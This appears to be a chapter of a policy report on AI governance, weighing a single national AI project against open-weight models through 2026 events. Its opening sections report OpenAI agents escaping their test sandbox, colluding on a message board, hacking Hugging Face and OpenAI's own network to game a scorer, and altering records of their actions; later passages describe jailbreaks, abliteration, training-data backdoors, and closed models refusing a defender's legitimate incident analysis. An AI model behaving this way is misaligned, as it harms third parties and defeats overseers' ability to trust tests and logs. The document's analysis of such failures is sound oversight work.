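A developer can keep a model away from criminals and still lose control of it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did release, also took part. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it used for customers. Many copies worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

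The agents broke these restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own programs on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also reached parts of other services, including a customer's account at the cloud company Modal Labs. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models.

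About 1,200 agents had shared discoveries on a message board they had made, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026) published these figures with a summary of an investigation by two organisations that study advanced AI, METR and his own, Redwood Research. More than half of the agents on the board took part, so the problem was not limited to rare faults in a few copies.

The agents' motive was also more troubling than it first appeared. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been looking for the answers to their test. The outside investigators found that within four hours the agents had worked out how to cheat on any of the tasks. They then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could trick it, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue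 AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). They also altered records of their own actions.

The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI's version didn't, so their effort achieved nothing. People who supervise AI rely on tests and records of this kind, so trying to falsify them is more serious than trying to look up the answers, even when the falsification fails.

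OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour partly to the company's training. Earlier versions had sometimes cheated in training by exploiting their surroundings, and OpenAI's automatic scoring had rewarded them for it. The test also included 198 tasks, of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

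Some agents recorded doubts in their written reasoning. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then reminded itself of the goal. When another stopped before running a program on Hugging Face's servers, a third told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. This behavior resembles the collusion that Hammond and colleagues describe among AI systems with different owners, but all these agents belonged to one company. A single project could run far more copies on one network, so keeping development in one place would not remove the danger of collusion.

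### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; staff on call decide that the test can continue |
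| 4–5 July | The agents' activity puts an internal service out of action; security staff repair it, which also wipes the message board, and OpenAI restarts the tests |
| 8 July | Agents create a new message board |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data |
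| 19 July | A security alarm leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents and announces it the next day |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

Staff first noticed unauthorised internet use about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and the alarm on 27 June came two weeks before it. OpenAI had the information and the power to act. One team knew about the message board in May, but the leaders who dealt with the failure in July didn't, so they repaired the damage without understanding its cause.

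Hastings-Woodhouse's rule that any technical employee can have training halted would have helped only if an employee had recognised the danger. The staff who answered the June alarm were able to stop the test but decided they didn't need to. Her requirement for an immediate report whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability might have helped more, because the people in charge would then have seen the May observations alongside the June alarm.

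The delay also harmed OpenAI. Between 13 and 19 July the agents turned to its internal network, gained control of part of its cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI says its products and customers' data were not affected. In a single project, a similar failure could expose the country's most valuable model weights and the systems meant to guard them.

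OpenAI told the public within a day of learning that its agents were responsible, whereas the Soviet government never admitted the military's part in the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. OpenAI deserves credit for its speed, but silence would have been risky because Hugging Face had already announced the attack, reported it to the police and begun to investigate. Hugging Face could act as a check on OpenAI because it had good security, was free to publish and was outside OpenAI's control. If a secret project's agents broke into a system that belonged to the project or to the government, outsiders might never hear of it.

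The outside investigation was unusually open for the industry. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 records of agents' work, including their reasoning, but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the missed warnings in May and June, the attack on OpenAI's own network after 13 July and the eventual discovery, so what the public knows about how OpenAI handled those events comes mainly from OpenAI. The company also didn't publish the instructions it had given the agents. An inspector of a single project would need the power to decide what to examine, because the organisation under investigation may choose a period that covers bad behaviour by its AI agents but not by its managers.

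Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests before release. Anadolu Agency reports that Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations, in tests going back to April. The public may have learned of the first case about three months after it happened. If so, Anthropic was either slow to detect the break-ins, perhaps finding them only when it went back through its records, or slow to tell people about them.

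We can't tell from these cases how often such accidents happen. Nobody has published how many tests each company ran, and a developer that looks carefully for accidents and reports them will seem worse than one that does neither. But three large developers had the same kind of failure within a few months, which suggests a shared cause, such as testing persistent agents with weak barriers and poor supervision. Merging several developers reduces the total risk much less when they all share the same flaw, as the calculations on common causes showed.

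### How Hugging Face defended itself

Supporters of open-weight models often cite Hugging Face's response to the attack. At a conference in November, a software executive said Hugging Face had used open models because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable frontier ones (Cybernews, *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*). If that were right, it would be strong evidence that restricted release leaves defenders helpless.

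Hugging Face's own account is different. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with closed frontier models, using their ordinary commercial services. The events contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which it ran on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days.

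So the closed models were available and capable enough, but they refused this work because of faults in the safeguards and in the list of approved users. OpenAI had a scheme to give trusted security teams fuller access, but it added Hugging Face only after the attack. Anthropic had begun a similar scheme by May. If Hugging Face had joined one of these schemes before the attack, it might not have needed an open-weight model.

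The company would still have had another reason to use an open-weight model. Because it ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, the attackers' data, including stolen passwords, did not have to leave the company. A customer could get the same benefit from a closed model only if the developer installed a copy on the customer's premises, which would make the weights harder to protect.

Some people drew more sweeping conclusions. David Sacks, a former adviser on AI to President Trump, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that attackers don't respect safeguards and that open models are the fastest way to equip every defender. His business depends on open models, but the company was more cautious in its statement. It said that the case was not an argument against safeguards on closed models,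 and advised defenders to choose a model they could run themselves and check it before they needed it.

The case does show that a single project would need a way to give defenders access quickly. In June about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview or were about to get it, but Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and volunteers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. No developer can predict which of them attackers will target next. A project that alone controlled the best models would have to approve a hospital or a small software company within hours, or let it apply in advance, without also approving criminals posing as victims. Otherwise defenders would keep open-weight models in reserve, if any were good enough.

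### Pauses and delays

The developers also held back some of their systems in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI switched off and encrypted the research model that had led it and accepted stricter controls that slowed its research. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. It also delayed Astra's release.

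Despite the new safeguards, another agent in training reached the internet without permission on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its tasks.

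These decisions slowed OpenAI down and probably cost it money. They are evidence against the simplest race models, in which a company that is close to its rivals never stops. But most of the decisions followed an accident. The one on GPT-6.1 Astra is the most encouraging, because the company acted on a test result before the public had the model. An organisation with one large model under its control can make such a decision in a day.

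Anthropic's best-known delay in developing a model came before any accident with that model. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes the announcement alongside critics who thought the laws he proposed were too weak. Outsiders can't easily check what the company did during the delay, or whether it would have been ready to start sooner.

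Six weeks is a short time by most estimates of what safety requires. It is less than 3 per cent of the 51 months that the best shared pace adds, compared with racing, in Gan's model. Gan's figures are guesses, but six weeks is also short compared with the rate at which models are improving at hacking. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a developer six weeks behind would have models that can complete tasks only about a fifth shorter.

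The value of the time depends more on how the developers used it than on how long it lasted. OpenAI spent part of its pause on better monitoring of agents' reasoning, stronger barriers around tests and tighter control of weights, all to address faults it had just discovered. A few weeks may be enough for such repairs, though the September incident suggests that they took longer than OpenAI had hoped. Basic research into whether a model's aims are safe needs far more time.

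### The effect of rivalry

These events happened while the companies were competing, so they aren't direct evidence of how a single project would behave. Without competitors, a company might have stopped its tests in May to find out what the agents were doing, or waited until Fable's safeguards had survived months of attack. There is no public evidence that the staff on call in June let the test continue because of commercial pressure, but people on tight schedules may keep going without being told to.

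A single project would probably still have other faults. It would need to find out how dangerous its models were, and one way is to test them without safeguards. It could accidentally reward cheating during training. Its teams could fail to share what they knew, perhaps more often if secrecy rules forbade them to discuss it. The Manhattan Project had no close competitor, yet two of its scientists died after careless experiments on the same piece of plutonium.

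Competition also produced some of the caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a safety practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in it. This is his account of his own company's influence, but there is at least one public example. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and OpenAI then made a similar promise.

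On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the field to have this influence, which also encourages others to build superintelligence faster. He thinks the influence isn't worth the added speed if even the best company's standards are far too low. He adds that developers have given evaluators some access but not the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A single project would have no domestic rivals to hide its methods from, but it would have foreign ones, and military secrecy could limit evaluators' access even more than commercial secrecy does.

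The most important difference may be who can make a developer stop. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and other states told the company to preserve its documents. Hugging Face published its own findings, customers could go elsewhere, and journalists had sources in several companies who understood the technology. A national project would face less competitive pressure to hurry, but also less outside pressure to explain itself, unless the law creating it gave someone outside the power to investigate and halt its work.

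## Evidence from freely downloadable models

OpenAI had the only copies of the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so it could switch the model off. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall them or see what people do with them.

Publishing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. A company that rents out a model usually trains it to refuse harmful requests and runs separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. The screening programs stay on the company's servers, so a downloaded model has only its trained refusals, which users can remove. They can retrain the model on examples in which it complies, or use a technique called abliteration, which finds the pattern of activity inside the model that accompanies refusals and edits the weights to suppress it. According to the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank,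 changing a model's behaviour takes little skill or money, and Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced models without their safeguards.

In return, users gain control. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to anyone, and no supplier can withdraw or alter the model. Researchers can also repeat one another's tests on exactly the same system. For example, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* recounts a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws if the request mentioned a politically sensitive subject such as Tibet. Anyone can download R1 and check this result.

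But users can't tell from the weights how a developer made a model. NVIDIA's page on Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model of mid-2026, lists its training data as undisclosed. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, cites research showing that as few as 250 poisoned documents in the training data can create a back door in a language model. It adds that no public evidence shows that a government has planted one in a Chinese model, but users have no reliable way to rule it out.

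### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, under a licence that let almost anyone copy and reuse it. The model had 671 billion parameters (individual weights) and performed nearly as well as the best closed models of the time, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Later open-weight models were larger. The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open AI model* puts Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 1 trillion parameters and DeepSeek's V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion.

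Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Moonshot concedes in *Kimi K3* (2026) that the model trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. On one independent test of office work, however, only Fable 5 scored higher than K3.

Download counts suggest that open-weight models have spread widely and that Chinese developers now lead. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in cumulative downloads by August 2025 and were more than 400 million ahead by March 2026.

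The best-known figure is Alibaba's claim of more than 3 billion downloads for its Qwen models. Fortune (2026) and The Straits Times' *Alibaba’s AI models reach 3 billion downloads, outpacing Meta and Google* (2026) compare it with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Alibaba's total isn't comparable with the other two because it covers several platforms, while they cover only Hugging Face. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a report from the Chinese trade body CCPIT, puts Hugging Face's own count for Qwen in 2026 at about 2.05 billion. That is about five times Google's total, rather than the seven times implied by the mismatched figures.

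Even the correct download count is a poor measure of how many people use powerful AI. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* calls downloads a very noisy measure of use. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026) reports from Hugging Face's data that tiny models, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters, account for 83 per cent of downloads, and models with more than 100 billion for about 1 per cent. No model released in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary of the same data.

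People who want to use a large model usually rent it, so the number of tokens a model processes is more informative than its number of downloads. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2 per cent of tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30 per cent at their peaks in 2025. By April 2026, Chinese developers' models handled over 45 per cent of weekly tokens. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who like to switch between models, so these models' share elsewhere may be lower.

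### Who can run a model this large

When Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that they take up 1.56 terabytes. Most of the 2.8 trillion weights use 4 bits, or half a byte, each. At that size, all of them would need about 1.4 terabytes, but Moonshot keeps some at higher precision. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold about 1 per cent of the model.

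K3 contains 896 groups of weights, called experts, and uses 16 of them for each token. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, 104 billion parameters are active at a time. Using only part of the model reduces the computing needed for each token, but nearly the whole model still has to be in memory because the next token may use different experts.

Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips together have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, which is enough to run K3 for a small number of users. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for efficient service. Featherless AI, which rents out models and so has an interest in making ownership look expensive, mentions $740,000 of hardware. At Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens, that money would buy about 49 billion, so most users would save money by renting.

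Ord pointed out that high costs do less to stop an attacker with one narrow aim. At $5 an hour per chip, renting eight would cost $960 a day. The attacker could then load a version of K3 without its refusals. The company that owned the chips might notice suspicious activity, but it wouldn't normally read the requests as a model's developer can.

Everyone else depends on companies that host the model. Seven of them already offered K3 through OpenRouter when Moonshot released the weights, most at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Moonshot's licence, as quoted by Willison, requires any hosting business with revenue above $20 million in a year, including its affiliates' revenue, to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. DeepSeek's licence for R1 was much less restrictive.

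Publishing K3 therefore gave control of the model to governments, companies, universities and perhaps some criminal groups, but not to ordinary people. It still dispersed power more than if everyone had to rent access from one developer. If one host closes a customer's account, the customer can go to another, which protects dissidents and hospitals but also makes it harder to exclude criminals.

Smaller models spread control among more people, but they tend to be less capable. *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial exams, found a correlation of 0.82 between size and score among nine open-weight models. But one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, beat three models in the trillion-parameter range despite having about half as many parameters. Volunteers also make models easier to run by storing the weights with fewer bits. Hugging Face (2026) found that independent developers' share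 of downloads rose from 17 per cent before 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. It also found that individuals and small groups mostly adapted and redistributed models that others had built.

Claims about savings come mainly from companies with an interest in making them. Cybernews reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 per cent by moving 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools to Chinese open-weight models. This is Revolut's own figure, and the report gives neither the sums involved nor any comparison of the engineers' output. Featherless AI claims a saving of 95 per cent for work that cost $7,592 on its own service and would have cost about $150,000 a month on Anthropic's Claude Opus. Savings this large are plausible when a cheaper model does the job well enough, but these examples are little evidence about tasks that need the best model.

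### How open-weight models respond to harmful requests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has run the most detailed public tests of Chinese models' safeguards. In 2025 it made overtly malicious requests using common jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. According to the Manhattan Institute, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of these requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams.

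A newer Chinese model did better. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers ran the downloaded weights on CAISI's own servers and gave the model 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, both without a jailbreak and with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. The jailbreak often made its answers less detailed.

The result was different when nobody stated a malicious purpose. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building attacks on known software flaws, with up to 300 steps for each, and it never refused. Defenders do such work too, so a model that refused it all would be less useful to them. But GLM-5.2's refusals would hardly hinder criminals who leave out their purpose. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the test, though less often than the other Chinese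 models.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't by itself make it comply with malicious requests. In CAISI's 2025 tests, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss was at least as good as every DeepSeek model at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of an AI agent through instructions hidden in an email or document. The gap between American and Chinese models therefore partly reflects how developers train them. Better training protects honest users and stops careless attackers, but CAISI warns that misuse may be easier than its results suggest, because it didn't test versions with the refusals removed.

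In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3's hacking ability shortly before its weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers 41 tasks based on flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, and a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that the UK institute had used to test Claude Mythos Preview.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
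|---|---|---|
| Chrome tasks in which the model could run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The testers had switched off the American models' screening programs, so the table compares the models' abilities, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. K3 was well behind the best models, but it completed one attack, which shows that it can sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network without human help once someone gives it a way in. When the institute tested Mythos Preview in April, the second-best model averaged 16 steps, and three months later a model that anyone could download did about as well.

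Each organisation that runs an open-weight model such as K3 has to choose and build its own safeguards. Anzen Research, which independently audited K3, cautions that some of its refusal figures reflect the hosting company's filters as well as the model. Whether accidents happen also depends on the host or user. Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear, and advises users to give it explicit limits.

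### The record of misuse

The clearest documented harm from open models involves sexual images of children. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material. The charity has observed that offenders prefer open models because they run offline on the offender's own device, where almost nobody can detect or block the output. The models that make these images are far smaller than K3, so the high cost of running the largest models does not prevent this crime.

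There is little public evidence of serious crimes committed with open-weight language models. GLM-5.3's attack on Firefox was a research demonstration, and the break-in at Hugging Face came from closed models.

The best-known case of AI-assisted espionage also involved a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The attackers told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security company, and divided the work into small tasks that seemed harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, though some of the passwords it reported finding didn't work. Outsiders have had to rely largely on Anthropic's account because the company published few technical details.

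This case shows that keeping the weights private doesn't stop determined attackers from misusing a model. But Anthropic noticed the campaign, closed the accounts and warned the victims. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, the victims would have had to detect the attack themselves, and probably nobody would have known how much of the work AI had done.

Because misuse of closed models is more visible, the known cases are a poor guide to the real rates. Suppose that developers discover and report half of the serious misuse of closed models, but investigators trace only one in 20 cases involving open-weight models. Ten known cases with closed models and one with an open-weight model would be consistent with 20 real cases of each. The small number of known cases involving open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that they are safe, and it can't be used to estimate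 how dangerous they are.

An attacker who loses access to a closed model can also switch to an open-weight one. In 2025 that would probably have meant using a much weaker model. Open-weight models are now only months behind closed ones, so closing an account sets the attacker back less than it did then.

### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

The fear of biological weapons depends on whether AI helps people do practical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The study randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

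The trial centered on three tasks that resemble the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The virus was a type that laboratories use to carry genes and that isn't known to cause disease. Participants got safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

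Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance. More people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69 per cent against 55 per cent), and they did so about six days sooner. They also got further through the detailed steps of the other tasks, but the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

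Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial, which included handling small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate was 1.3, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.4. Since 6.6 per cent of the internet group completed all three, those limits correspond to success rates of about 5 and 16 per cent with AI.

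The trial was too small to be reassuring. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and let participants do the steps separately rather than as one project.

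The trial used only closed models, but their screening programs were off, so the results are a reasonable guide to what a beginner could have done with an equally capable open-weight model. The tested models may still have refused some requests because of their training. In mid-2025, an open-weight model of that ability would probably have given most beginners only modest help.

The trial can't settle the question for the models of 2026. Better models and specialised biology tools may avoid many of the errors that held people back, such as wrong DNA sequences. People have also had another year to learn how to use AI. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, which anyone could download in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, which is newer than every model in the trial. General ability may not carry over to laboratory advice, so only a new trial could show how much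 has changed. Trained biologists might also gain much more than beginners from the same system, because they are better able to notice a model's mistakes and ask for what is missing.

### Open weights or frontier development?

Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, says that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Mazin Gilbert, who leads a foundation for AI agents within the Linux Foundation, replies in the same Cybernews report that closed models have vulnerabilities too, and that people can fix the ones they can see. Gilbert's argument is strong for flaws that endanger users, such as vulnerability to hijacking, because users want those flaws fixed. It doesn't work for misuse, since a criminal has no reason to install a version that refuses more requests. Princen is right that publication removes some protections, but the total risk also depends on how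 capable the model is and what defenders gain from it.

In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) is concerned about how fast the gap is closing and highlights the UK institute's warning that defenders have little time left to prepare. But he also thinks open-weight models can look stronger than they are, because they sometimes do worse than closed ones on unfamiliar problems. K3's results fit this description, since the model nearly matched the best models at office work but was far behind at hacking.

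According to 4o4 AI's summary, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argues that attackers need computing power and the right software as well as the weights. That excludes many amateurs for now, but it is less of an obstacle for well-funded groups, which can rent chips and write software. antirez, a well-known programmer's blog, defends openness on different grounds, arguing that restrictions would leave many volunteer maintainers without good tools for finding flaws, while determined attackers could retrain open-weight models for hacking. This argument is strongest where closed developers are slow to approve defenders, as Hugging Face found in July.

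Many participants in the debate have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Microsoft, Mistral and other companies that build or sell products using open weights signed an open letter in favour of them in July 2026. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow. The signatories argue that open weights help competition and so keep a few companies from capturing the gains from AI. K3 partly supports this argument, because customers can choose among several hosts, but its licence gives Moonshot power over the largest hosts.

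Others think frontier development is the more urgent danger. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that nobody yet knows how to align AI, so the large companies' technology isn't safe even before hobbyists get it. If the companies did learn to make their models safe, he expects their lead of about six months to give them time to warn everyone and prepare for dangerous open-weight models. This is a good argument about AI takeover if the safer models are strong enough to stop the others and people use the time to prepare. It is weaker for biological weapons, because six months might not be long enough to produce and distribute a defence.

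The lead also depends on the closed developers continuing to advance. If they stopped for six months to work on safety while open-weight developers carried on at the same speed, the lead would be gone. But open-weight developers might not be able to keep up that speed alone. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot used answers from Anthropic's Fable to train K3. Fable had been available for no more than about six weeks when Moonshot announced K3, so it could have contributed only to the later stages of training. If open-weight developers rely heavily on closed models, slowing the closed developers would slow them too, whereas restricting open weights would not make the closed developers' own models safer.

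## The political prospects of each path

By late 2026 neither the United States nor China had settled on one of the two paths. The United States had not merged its AI companies or banned open-weight models. China's leaders praised openness in July but proposed export controls on the country's largest models in October.

### Washington's programmes

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, but its proposal was less centralised than that comparison suggests. The commission wanted Congress to let the government sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. These contracts would have paid several competitors to pursue AGI while leaving them as separate businesses.

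In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The mission's purpose is to speed up science. The Department of Energy is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, so that researchers can train specialised models and use AI agents to plan experiments. AI companies joined as partners but kept their staff, their chips and their frontier models.

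On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says it also advocates steps like Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Gizmodo reported that five days after the signing, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

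A merger would have to transfer the companies' weights, chips and researchers to one organisation and forbid everyone else from training frontier models. The measures described above do neither. A president probably couldn't force a merger alone. When President Truman seized steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes. A merger would therefore need a new law and a great deal of money, unless the companies agreed to it.

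The government also has less reason to own the companies if it can control them in other ways. The best example is the export-control order that cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody.

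The order was an unpublished letter, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners, and Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that OpenAI then agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6.

For a few weeks, several companies developed frontier models while the government decided who could use the best of them. The government imposed this control much faster than it could have merged the companies. But the order restricted access to the models, not their training, so it gave the companies no reason to stop racing.

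The June order also alarmed other countries. At that month's G7 summit, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could cut off access overnight, it would harm both the economies that rely on American AI and the companies that sell it. Dawn links the restrictions to growing interest in open models, and reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55 to 33 per cent between January and June. Most of that period came before the order, so lower prices and better Chinese models probably explain more of the fall than the order does. Still, a government that wants other countries to accept its monopoly has to persuade them that it won't cut them off, and the order made that harder.

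### Calls for public ownership

Interest in public ownership of AI companies extends from the left to a Republican White House. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public should own half of the large AI companies. Adam Thierer criticises this and similar ideas in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns companies outright, from "soft" forms such as shares and profit-sharing. He cites reports that senior Trump administration officials had held preliminary talks about soft arrangements with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic.

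Thierer, whose institute favours free markets, objects that competition is how people discover which ideas work. If the government were a part owner, officials would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to pursue. He expects less innovation, weaker national competitiveness and threats to free speech, and would rather use broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

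Some supporters of a single project would accept slower innovation because they want more time for safety work. They have a weaker answer to the worry about political favouritism. Officials who choose a technical approach for the whole country could choose a dangerous one, and no competitor would be left to try another.

Government half-ownership could reduce racing without merging the companies into a single project. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, five hostile teams (each with an enmity of 1) that know nothing about anyone's capability have a 60 per cent chance of disaster when skill matters moderately (*μ* = 2). A government that owned half of every company would gain equally whichever one won, so its enmity would be zero. If managers gave its interests as much weight as those of private shareholders, the average enmity would fall to 0.5 and the chance of disaster from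 60 to 20 per cent.

The result depends on what the government wants. A treasury that came to rely on the dividends might press all the companies to earn more and go faster. Because the government would be both regulator and investor, it might also hesitate to delay a release when the delay would cost it money.

### Would rivals sabotage a monopoly?

Foreign governments could try to stop a national project by force. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Their reasoning has four steps:

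1. A country that built superintelligence and controlled it could dominate every other country.
2. A country that built it and lost control could endanger everybody.
3. Rivals would find both outcomes intolerable, so they would want to stop the project before it succeeded.
4. They would have the means, from spying and hacking into training runs to, as a last resort, attacking data centres.

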